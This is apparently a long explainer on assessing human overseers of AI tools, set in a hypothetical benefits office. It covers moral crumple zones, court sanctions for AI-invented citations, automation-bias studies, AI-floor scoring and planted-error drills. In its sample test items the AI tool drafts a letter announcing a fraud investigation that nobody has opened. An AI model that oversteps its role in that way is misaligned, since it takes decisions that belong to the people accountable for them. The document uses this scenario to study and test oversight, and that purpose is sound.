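| When he must escalate or refuse | He refers suspected fraud, reports errors to the team that maintains the tool, and does not decide a claim if he cannot open the file | He refers every awkward claim to his team leader, or never refers any |

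The office has to settle these answers before it can test anyone on them. If it has never told caseworkers how thoroughly to check a summary, a caseworker who skims one has not broken a rule. For refusals, a usable starting point is the Scottish Government guidance against relying on AI where nobody can explain the decision or review it properly. Under the same guidance, the people who run a service are no less responsible for the service's decisions when they use AI, so a manager who buys a tool cannot pass all of that responsibility on to the caseworkers.

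### Liability and the feeling of responsibility

Liability is a legal fact about who may have to pay or face a penalty. If the office wrongly refused the warehouse worker's claim and she lost her flat, in many countries she would seek compensation from the office, not the caseworker, even if he knew that the decision was his.

The law can also hold people responsible for things they barely control. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. An autopilot, GPS and a flight management system control almost everything a modern aircraft does in the air, but under US aviation rules the pilots remain legally responsible for its operation throughout.

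Feeling responsible is a motive, distinct from knowing what one is accountable for. One caseworker may know exactly which decisions are his and not care about them, while another worries so much that he refers every claim to his team leader. An office can teach staff the four answers in an afternoon, but it cannot teach them to care by the same means. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids may weaken users' sense of being moral agents and so erode accountability. If so, a caseworker who has used the tool for years could still recite the rules correctly but no longer think of the refusals as his own.

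### Control, knowledge and tracing

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Sterz and colleagues build their conditions for effective oversight on the same idea. A caseworker is not to blame for the result if the software rejects every correction, or if the caseworker never received the relevant letter.

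When someone should have known something, the fault often lies in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A caseworker who stopped opening files in March cannot excuse a wrong decision in June by saying he did not know the hours were wrong. If he stopped because his manager had cut the time for each claim to two minutes, much of the responsibility traces back to the manager.

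In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven extended this idea from individuals to systems of many people and machines. They proposed two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. A fraud score does this badly if it rises with every payment from a relative, whether or not the payment counts as income.

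The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects, given their role.

One person must have both kinds of understanding. In their military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in the rent office. The supplier's developers know that the summary stops at Monday, but assume that caseworkers will read later letters. The caseworker knows that the decision is his, but assumes that the summary is complete. Together they know everything necessary, but neither has both kinds of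 understanding, so the claimant's lost job goes unnoticed.

The tracing condition is a strong argument for testing understanding and responsibility in the same person. An office that trained its technicians in the tool's limits and its caseworkers in their duties could get high scores from both groups and still fail the condition if no one person had learned both. However, the condition is less demanding than a competence, because someone may be "in a position to understand" a tool just by having access to its manual, while an overseer has to have read it.

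### Can knowing one's role close a responsibility gap?

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The case of the missing letter can look like one, since neither the developers nor the caseworker did anything they recognised as wrong. But once the office has told the caseworker that the summary has a cut-off date and that reading any later letters is his job, he knows his role and is responsible if he skips them.

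Nobody can see some patterns in a single claim, such as higher scores for everyone with irregular hours. Making a caseworker responsible for fairness between groups therefore gives him a duty he cannot carry out. The office could blame him for unfair results, but nobody would be in control of them. To avoid this, the office must give the job to the people who monitor the tool over many cases.

Some gaps in responsibility may remain however much people know. A tool may fail in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, even if the supplier tested it properly, the office monitored it and the caseworker checked the file. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, as with some accidents that do not involve AI. The claimant still needs money for her rent, and the office can correct the decision, explain what happened and compensate her whether or not anyone was at fault. The office can therefore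 guarantee this kind of accountability even when nobody is morally responsible, and it can decide in advance who will carry out these steps.

### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility to a person also risks blaming them unfairly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

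One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

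Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident and chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves, to save time and money.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to accounts that stop there. Her cases are a few famous accidents, and much of her evidence is press coverage, so the cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person but not how often it does.

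The benefits caseworker is an obvious person to blame for a wrong refusal, because his name is on the letter and the supplier's is not. Similarly, if an AI tool misread three hundred contracts, an inquiry would quickly find the people who had approved the summaries, but it would take longer to find whoever had decided that each of them should approve forty a day.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position that the companies that design, build or introduce a new technology, rather than the workers who use it, should answer for the dangers it brings to work. They imagine a forklift driver whose vehicle has an AI emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver brakes by hand just in time. No record shows whether the sensors,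 the training data or the AI system was at fault. If the driver had been a second slower, he could not have proved that the machine had failed.

The unions' point about records is a good one, even though they have an interest in defending workers. A driver or caseworker cannot give an honest account of an accident if only the supplier can find out what the system did. The unions' position is less helpful when the worker could see the error himself. If a caseworker approves 20 hours when the payslips in front of him show 11, the tool's designer made the first mistake, but it seems the caseworker should still have to explain his approval.

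### Whoever signs the work answers for it

Peh and colleagues base their marking on the principle that the person who sends a piece of work is responsible for it, however it was produced. They say employers, courts and publishers now hold this principle too. Their practical reasons are that the recipient sees only the finished work, and that nobody can reliably detect which passages an AI drafted.

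Courts have applied the principle many times to lawyers who filed documents citing cases that do not exist. The best-known early ruling is *Mata v. Avianca* of June 2023, which concerned a filing with ten invented cases by a lawyer who had used ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. At the end of 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company blog Vaquill.

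The total has therefore tripled in a little over nine months, but it includes many people who are not lawyers. Of the 50 most recent entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. A few concerned people whose job is to catch such errors. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The list also names a prosecutor and a judge in Georgia, where the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. The list leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed, so nobody can use it to calculate how often lawyers fail to check.

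The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), her brief in a federal case cited four invented cases. When the judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and at a hearing she offered three other cases with different courts, dates or slightly different names. She confirmed only under the judge's questioning that she had used AI and could not find the four cases.

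The federal court ordered her to pay 7,500 dollars. The suspension also covered neglect of other clients and false statements to courts, so it does not show what penalty an otherwise honest and diligent lawyer would receive for four invented citations.

How a lawyer responds to AI errors seems to matter a good deal. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but issued 3,000-dollar sanctions against only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. A Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the Bar, and the headline of Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic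 AI Use* suggests that he did not apologize.

Other rulings have involved larger sums or fabricated material other than case law. An Ontario lawyer had to pay 31,150 dollars in costs to the provincial law society, the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly 39,000 dollars to the opponents who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

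Lawyers also have a written standard for checking, which the benefits caseworker may lack. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules, under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This instruction is clear because a lawyer can look up a case and read the passage. Lawyers have to do this even when they use a specialist tool, however accurate it is. The same article cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer systems may do better.

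These rulings do not contradict Elish, because the lawyers could check what they were responsible for in a way that the operators at Three Mile Island could not. A lawyer can find out within minutes whether a case exists, and nobody forces her to file a brief she has not read. Holding the person who signs accountable is fair to the extent that they could have checked.

The caseworker can compare the figure of 20 hours with the payslips, so he should answer for that figure. He cannot examine how the tool arrived at the score of 81, so the supplier and the office must answer for the score, and he answers only for what he did with it. If he has too many claims to open any payslips, the office has taken away the control that made it fair to hold him accountable for the hours.

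Peh and colleagues propose a test that helps to separate serious errors from ordinary ones. An error is serious only if it is in the work or the recorded use of the AI, someone can point to it, it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, and a competent person working without AI would practically never make it. The four non-existent cases clearly count as serious. The 20-hour error probably does not, since a tired caseworker could misread "up to 20 hours" without AI. The caseworker should still correct it, but disciplining him would be harsh, because people made this kind of slip before the tool arrived.

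### Whether accountability makes people check

Managers often hope that people will check more carefully if they know they will have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by giving people a simulated task and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They counted how often people missed a problem because the aid had not flagged it, and how often they followed the aid despite better evidence against it. People made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

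What people are accountable for matters. A caseworker who must account for the accuracy of his decisions has a reason to open the payslips, but an office that judges him only by how many claims he closes should not expect the benefit found in that experiment.

Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into both kinds of error. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who said afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

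Perhaps the instruction added little because airline pilots are already accountable for their flights. The second finding is a correlation that the researchers looked for after the experiment, and careful people may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. It still fits the distinction between knowing one is accountable and feeling it, since all the pilots presumably knew they were responsible for the aircraft but only some acted that way.

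*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a study in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students with an aid that was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. This suggests that accountability can prevent the extra errors people make with a less reliable aid, though the difference could also have disappeared because accountable students with the better aid made more errors.

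Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015), a review of the research, links it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age, and notes that it can both reduce and amplify cognitive biases. According to one of its sources, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, accountability makes people think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to someone who is well informed, whose own view they do not know, and who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision.

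People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it. A caseworker whose team leader dislikes generous decisions will find it easier to defend a refusal that agrees with the score. An office could apply Lerner and Tetlock's finding by telling caseworkers at the start of the week that a colleague from another team will pick five claims and ask how they checked them. The five would include claims in which the caseworkers accepted the tool's output.

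These experiments varied whether people had to answer for their work, or asked how accountable they felt, but none tested what people knew about their role. They provide reasonable evidence that accountability can improve checking, though the results are mixed and come mostly from simulated flying and combat. The claim that it helps people to know exactly which decisions are theirs rests on argument and on cases like the lawyers', but it would be easy to test. An office could give half of its caseworkers a clear list of who decides what, then compare how many of the right cases each half sends to the fraud unit.

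### Three ways to test it

Scenario questions are the cheapest method. The office could ask, "The score is 92 and you think a bank statement is forged. Who decides whether to investigate?" A wrong answer is informative because someone who does not know the rule can follow it only by luck. The office learns less from a right answer, since the candidate has picked a described action instead of doing the work. Peh and colleagues note that these situational judgement tests do predict job performance, but test judgement "at one remove".

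A harder test is to give the candidate real work in which the AI offers to make a decision that belongs to someone else. Peh and colleagues define success as finished work that makes no decision outside the candidate's role and passes each such decision, with what is known, to the person who owns it. A caseworker who just writes "please advise" to the fraud unit would fail, because they have respected the unit's authority but not given it the information it needs to decide.

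The test task must not give away the answer. In one simulation, the AI mostly handed a decision back to the person responsible for it when the materials contained two sentences that suggested doing so. After the researchers removed those sentences, it recommended a course of action in 7 or 8 of 10 runs. If the test file includes a note that only the fraud unit may investigate, the AI may use it to work out the answer for the candidate. The rule should appear where it would at work, somewhere in the staff manual.

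The test also needs cases that the candidate should decide alone. Peh and colleagues count it as a false alarm when work is held or refused although no written rule is broken. Without cases to decide alone, a caseworker who referred everything to the team leader would get full marks, but in the office he would create a backlog.

The third method is an escalation drill. The office places a summary with a known fault in a caseworker's ordinary queue and checks whether the caseworker reports it, how long that takes, and whether the maintenance team could act on the report. Staff should know that drills happen, though not when, and the claim should be invented so that nobody's rent is delayed. The drill also tests the office, which fails if the caseworker reports the fault within ten minutes but nobody reads the message for three weeks.

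### An item for the caseworker

The following item combines the last two methods. The candidate receives a claim with a score of 88. The file contains a lease for 650 euros a month, a March payslip for 640 euros with the amount in a different typeface from the rest of the page, and a bank statement showing that the employer paid 940 euros that month. The tool's summary gives the rent as 700 euros and the wages as 640. The tool has also drafted two letters, one refusing the claim for fraud and one telling the claimant that the office has opened an investigation.

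The staff manual contains these rules among many others. Caseworkers correct errors and decide claims. Only the fraud unit may open an investigation or contact a claimant about a suspected forgery, and a claim waits for the unit's answer even if the decision is then late. Staff report errors in summaries to the maintenance team.

The instructions to the candidate are:

> **Part A.** This claim is due today and your team leader is away until tomorrow. Deal with it as you would at work. You may use the AI tool and the staff manual. Write any notes and messages you would send.
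>
> **Part B.** The AI tool is now off. Who decides what happens next about the rent, and who about the payslip? If the claimant complains, who has to explain what you did today?

| Point | Award it if the candidate | Withhold it if the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| His own decision | Corrects the rent to 650 euros without asking permission | Leaves it at 700, or waits for the team leader to approve the correction |
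| Standard of checking | Names the lease, the payslip and the bank statement as his sources | Relies on the summary, or writes only that he "checked the file" |
| Someone else's decision | Sends neither letter and leaves the claim open for the fraud unit | Refuses the claim, asks the claimant about the payslip, or pays out on 640 euros |
| Escalation | Sends the fraud unit the payslip and the bank entry, says that he does not know the reason for the difference, and reports the wrong rent to the maintenance team | Reports only the score of 88, or states as a fact that she forged the payslip |
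| To whom he answers | Says in Part B that the rent is his decision and the investigation is the fraud unit's, and that he must explain his correction and referral to his team leader so that the office can answer the claimant | Names the tool or its supplier, or says that nobody has to explain because the claim is still open |

The candidate passes if he gets all five points. If he sends the letter about the investigation, he fails whatever else he gets right. The letter announces a decision that nobody has taken, and a competent caseworker without an AI tool would rarely write one like it. Markers should accept any sensible route, such as phoning the fraud unit and leaving a note on the file. A neutral message telling the claimant that her claim will take longer is also fine.

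The office should also write a second version with the same score of 88, an ordinary payslip for 940 euros and the same wrong rent. In that version, the caseworker should correct the rent and decide the claim the same day. If he refers the claim to the fraud unit only because of the score, he has not understood which decisions are his.

Even this item has a weakness, because people can give the approved answer in a test and not act on it at work. In the test, the candidate knows that somebody will read his notes, and he has one claim in front of him instead of forty. Almost any of the lawyers the courts fined could presumably have told an examiner that lawyers must check the cases they cite. Part B has a similar limit, because a fluent candidate may explain very well a decision he hardly thought about when he made it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that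 responsibility is more than a signatory's ability to answer questions afterwards, and that people develop judgement gradually, through practice against shared standards and the experience of failure.

Drills reduce the problem because the caseworker does not know which claim is the test. The office can also compare his answers with its records of his ordinary work. If he correctly refers a forged payslip in the test but has not sent the fraud unit any cases in two years, the office should find out why before relying on the result.

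## Designing a test and using it as evidence of compliance

The forged payslip mainly tests responsibility. The benefits office can test all three competences together by giving a candidate the warehouse worker's claim as ordinary work, with the AI tool running. The candidate receives the sixty-page file, Monday's summary and the score of 81, then decides the claim and writes a note explaining the decision. The employer's letter arrives halfway through. After the submission, the office switches off the AI tool and asks the candidate a few questions about the decision.

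| Part of the task | What earns the mark | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 81 | Explaining, with the AI off, what the score measures | Understanding |
| "20 hours a week" in the summary, 11 on the payslips | Correcting the hours | Judgement |
| Three suspicious-looking payments that the summary reports correctly | Leaving them as they stand | Judgement |
| The employer's letter | Taking the lost job into account | Understanding and judgement |
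| A letter, drafted by the tool, announcing a fraud investigation | Not sending it | Responsibility |

Psychologists call this a work-sample test. Such tests are among the better predictors of job performance, according to Peh and colleagues, although estimates of how well they predict it vary.

Testing everything in one file makes it hard to tell why a candidate made a mistake. A candidate who ignores the employer's letter may believe that the summary already covers it, or may know that it doesn't and still not read it. Peh and colleagues avoid this problem by having each question count for only one competency. An office that prefers the combined file can ask afterwards, "Which documents did the summary cover?" A candidate who answers correctly but ignored the letter needs practice in checking, not another explanation of the tool.

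One file is not enough, because people who do well on one task often do badly on the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic or better Python skills reviewed the work of a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits programs by itself. Some of its programs had faults that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the fault in 8% of attempts on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. An employer who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that nearly everyone was incompetent or that most people were competent, depending on the task.

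### The AI floor

A candidate who is allowed to use AI can paste the task into it and submit the reply unread. If the reply is good enough to pass, the test has measured the AI's ability rather than the candidate's. Calculators caused a milder version of this problem, and the US national school assessment sorts its mathematics questions by how much they depend on one. But a candidate with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can often do the whole task.

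In November 2026, Peh and colleagues published a method for dealing with this. They describe their own test, the SIAA Standard, which the Straits Institute for Applied AI is developing as a commercial product, so they have an interest in the method looking sound. Anyone can check their mathematics, but their evidence about the test warrants more caution.

They start from what they call cheap strategies, which take little effort and none of the skill the question is meant to test. Sending the AI's reply unchanged is one, and pasting in the task piece by piece is another. The AI floor of a question is the pass rate of the most successful cheap strategy. It enters the chance of passing like this:

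P(θ) = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

Here θ is the candidate's ability, F(θ) is the chance that someone of that ability can do the human part of the task, and c is the AI floor. Candidates who can do the human part pass, and the rest fall back on the AI and pass with probability c. Skill can therefore affect only the remaining share, 1 − c. The formula has the same form as the standard one for guessing in multiple-choice tests, except that c depends on how good the AI is, rather than mostly on the number of options, and can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

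Suppose a strong caseworker can do the human part of a question 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. Without a floor, their pass rates would differ by 60 percentage points. With a floor of one half, the strong caseworker passes 90% of the time and the weak one 60%, so the gap falls to 30 points.

The loss of precision is greater than the halved gap suggests, because many passes now occur by luck. With a floor of c, a question gives 1 − c/P(θ) of the information about a candidate that it would give without a floor. If a candidate has an even chance of doing the human part and the floor is 0.50, P is 0.75 and the question gives 1 − 0.50/0.75, or one third, of that information. The office would therefore need three such questions to replace one without a floor. For the same candidate, any floor c multiplies the number of questions needed by (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is only 22% more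 at a floor of 0.10. The loss is worse for weaker candidates, whom the office most wants to identify.

The formula simplifies how people behave. Real candidates edit part of the AI's reply and leave the rest, and they sometimes fail tasks they can do.

### Checking the floor, and checking it again

Testers can measure the floor before any candidate sees the question by having the AI attempt it many times and marking the results. If the floor were 0.10, the probability of the AI failing 29 times in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Testers therefore need at least 29 failures and no passes to conclude with 95% confidence that the floor is below 0.10. Peh and colleagues currently require only five runs for a new question, and five failures in a row show with the same confidence only that the floor is below 0.45. A test made of questions with floors of 0.45 would need about 2.6 times as many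 questions as a test without floors.

Testers also have to anticipate the strategies of lazy but clever candidates. Ten of the SIAA's 16 questions kept out a candidate who pasted the task into the AI once and copied the reply. Only three of those ten still kept candidates out in every condition when the simulated candidates pasted the task in pieces or relayed each new message to the AI.

A new model can make a good test question useless. Some questions have a low floor only because the current model makes a mistake that a careful person would correct. If the next model doesn't make that mistake, everyone passes. Peh and colleagues therefore treat a change of model as a new version of the test. The testers must measure every floor again, remove the questions the AI can now answer, and include some of the same questions in both versions so that old and new scores can be compared.

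Even editing a question can change its floor. In one task, the researchers added six facts to fill gaps in the background material. The human part of the task stayed the same, but the number of runs in which the AI made the mistake fell from 9 of 10 to 4 of 10.

Questions that depend on late information, such as the employer's letter, stay useful for longer. However, a candidate could paste the letter into the AI too, so the office would still have to check how the AI responds to it.

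### About 700 simulated runs and no real candidates

In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues saved about 700 runs in which a current commercial model attempted their questions using low-effort strategies. The model coped with many things that examiners use to make tasks harder. It used facts hidden behind a button once someone had pasted them in, followed a written rule in all 10 runs, and got a multi-step calculation right every time. The researchers also left an AI agent to answer customer messages overnight, including some that demanded refunds or contained fake orders to cancel purchases. The agent acted safely even when its instructions were a single line. A test cannot show that someone delegates badly if the agent does well even with poor instructions.

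The researchers then graded 155 runs of plain copying on 12 questions. One run reached the passing standard, on a question they have since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level, and 69 fell below it. This is encouraging, but the team had tested and revised its questions on the same model until copying stopped working, so copiers may do better with another model. The team also used an AI assistant to mark the 700 runs.

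The published results include no scores from real candidates. Simulated candidates were a poor substitute in at least one respect. When the researchers told the AI to play a careless candidate who shared too much data or checked too much, it mostly acted carefully anyway. Peh and colleagues say they still need real candidates, both those who copy and those who take care, human markers to compare with the automated one, and a study of whether results hold across different questions. They also need to check whether people of equal ability but different language backgrounds are equally likely to pass.

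The missing study that matters most to employers would compare test results with supervisors' judgements of candidates' real work. Until someone does it, nobody knows whether people who pass this test are better at overseeing AI in their jobs.

### Questions with the AI switched off

Once the candidate has submitted the work and can no longer change it, he loses access to the AI and answers short questions about what he sent. Peh and colleagues mark an answer right if it describes the work correctly, even if the work is wrong. Suppose a caseworker left the incorrect 20 hours in his decision. He is asked which figure he used and where he got it, and he answers "20, from the summary". He gets the mark for that answer but loses the mark for the hours in the decision. The office then knows that he made a mistake but knew what he had sent. A colleague who does not know which figure his decision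 uses has a different and probably more serious problem.

Programming teachers have used similar questions. In one study that Peh and colleagues cite, about a third of students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test. Under the SIAA Standard, candidates who cannot explain their work do not pass. Such questions may favour people who read and write fluently, which could disadvantage caseworkers who work in a second language.

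### Ceilings, averages and separate minimums

Peh and colleagues cap the result for a question when there is a serious failure, instead of subtracting marks. A failure that would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, such as sending a letter that announces an investigation nobody has opened, keeps the result below the basic level, however good the rest of the work is. A lapse of care, such as leaving a template field blank, keeps it below the passing standard. Some medical licensing examinations also fail candidates for certain critical errors, whatever their other marks. Peh and colleagues do not score speed, because that would reward people who send the AI's reply without reading it.

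The office also has to combine the results for the three competences. Suppose a caseworker knows what a score of 81 means and who may open an investigation, but approves most of the faulty summaries. He scores 90 for understanding, 90 for responsibility and 20 for judgement. His average is 67, so he would pass if the office required an average of 60, despite his low score for judgement.

General tests of AI skill often average their results. The Singapore Institute of Technology's self-assessment in *AI Diagnostic Tool* (Zhang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives one overall score from 0 to 100 and labels anyone between 45 and 79 "AI Literate". If its parts counted equally, a person with the caseworker's three results would get that label. A single score does little harm when people want a rough idea of where they stand, but it is a bad basis for appointing an overseer.

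With a separate minimum of 60 for each competence, the caseworker fails, and the office knows why. However, more people who are competent will fail through bad luck. Someone with a 90% chance of passing each part has only a 73% chance of passing all three, if the results are independent. Peh and colleagues found the same problem when they graded simulated tests with one question per area, because one careless slip meant failing the whole test. With two shorter questions per area, one slip no longer meant failing, but leaking private information still did. The office could also let people retake only the part they failed.

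Verí proposes separate minimum scores for workplace tests too, but notes that none of the studies he reviewed compared them with average scores. The case for separate minimums is still strong here, because knowing the rules cannot make up for missing errors.

### Setting the pass mark

The figure of 60 is arbitrary. In the Angoff method, a panel of people who know the job imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that this person would succeed. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates:

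C = p̄₁ + p̄₂ + … + p̄ₙ

Suppose the office uses four questions to test judgement. Three experienced caseworkers each estimate the probability that a barely competent colleague would correct the hours in one of them. Their estimates are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.7. Their averages for the other three questions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The four averages add up to 3.0, so the pass mark for judgement is three out of four. The panel would repeat this for understanding and responsibility.

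Judges have to remember that the candidate has an AI tool. If a barely competent caseworker could correct the hours himself 60% of the time and the AI floor is one half, he would pass that question 80% of the time, so the judges should enter 0.8. They should reconsider that figure when the model changes.

The method turns the panel's opinion into a number, so it works only if the panel has a realistic idea of the job. Peh and colleagues have not used such a panel yet. Their design team chose the SIAA's passing standard and checked it against simulated copiers.

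### Planted errors in live work

Someone who does well in a test may still stop checking during routine work. Airports deal with this by testing security staff while they work. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener notices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinical laboratories use a similar method. US rules require them to process samples whose results the inspectors know but the laboratory does not.

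The best evidence that detecting planted threats predicts detecting real prohibited items comes from four years of data at one European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed records of about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, along with almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images were more likely to find the real items, with the odds nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in catch rate.

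Assessing one screener takes many planted images. About 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, which is adequate for a first impression. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. More images were needed as screeners improved, because a test that nearly everyone passes does not distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Hofer and Schwaninger met the same difficulty in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) and recommended pooling data and using a large, representative library of threats.

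The benefits office may simply want to show that a caseworker catches more than 90% of errors. The calculation is the same as for the AI floor. Someone who catches exactly 90% would catch 29 planted errors in a row only 4.7% of the time, so catching all 29 supports the claim with 95% confidence. If she misses one, she needs to catch 45 out of 46 for the same confidence.

This standard is demanding, because a caseworker who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. A miss is therefore no reason to remove her from the job. The errors also have to vary, because 29 errors in working hours would test only whether she checks working hours. Someone who rejected every summary would also catch all 29, so the office must check how many correct summaries she rejects. The airport data had no usable figures for false alarms.

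### What planting errors costs

If the office plants an error in 2% of summaries and each caseworker handles forty claims a day, each caseworker will see 29 planted errors in about 36 working days. Ranking caseworkers would take more than a year if it required as many planted errors as ranking screeners. The office could reach 29 within days by pooling the results of all its staff, but a good average could hide one person who catches almost nothing.

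Writing good errors is also harder than it looks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them straight away. Better errors required deleting text as well as adding mistakes, for instance removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The office could likewise delete the sister's loan from a summary, which would be a more realistic error than changing the rent to 6,500 euros.

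The most serious risk is to real claimants: if the caseworker misses a planted error and nobody intervenes, a woman may lose her rent because of a test. At airports, the system gives feedback at once, and the screener then examines the bag again without the planted image. The office's software should similarly block any decision based on a planted error until someone has restored the correct summary. Invented claims, as in the escalation drills, are safer still, provided they look real. In an earlier study, screeners considered about a third of the planted images at one airport unrealistic.

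Feedback can also mislead people. A screener who reports something suspicious and learns that the system did not plant a threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a caseworker who queries a summary and learns that the office did not tamper with it could wrongly assume that the summary is accurate.

As with the drills, staff should know that the office plants errors, but people who suspect a test behave differently, so the results will probably be better than in ordinary work. The test may also help staff, since a recent failure seems to make people more alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, and only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed.

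Airports combine live tests with an examination. Staff can take QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*, which uses new images every year and has sections on recognising threats, recognising everyday items and general knowledge. The section on everyday items matters because a screener who cannot recognise a hairdryer will stop too many bags. The benefits office could use an annual examination to test staff's knowledge and how often they raise false alarms, and plant a few errors during the rest of the year to see whether they keep checking.

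### Checklists against empirical tests

An organisation can tick every box on a compliance checklist without its oversight reducing any risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, gives examples of what such a checklist might contain: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to over-trust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor can go through such a list in an afternoon, and most organisations will be tempted to prove compliance with one.

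The alternative is an empirical test. Overseers monitor the system for a set time, and researchers record whether the overseers notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. This gives evidence about what people do, but it is expensive and requires people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction research. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

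Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. That seems to rely too much on the checklist. Adam, the caseworker who approved all 200 summaries, could have completed every course and have a working override button, so his checklist would give a clear result and he would not be tested. It would be better to decide based on how much harm a missed error could do. A checklist is enough for a tool that sorts the office's post, but a tool that influences whether people can pay their rent justifies an empirical test even if every item on the checklist is met.

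The paper also warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. An office can guard against this by writing down the pass mark, the number of test files and the consequences of failing before anyone takes the test.

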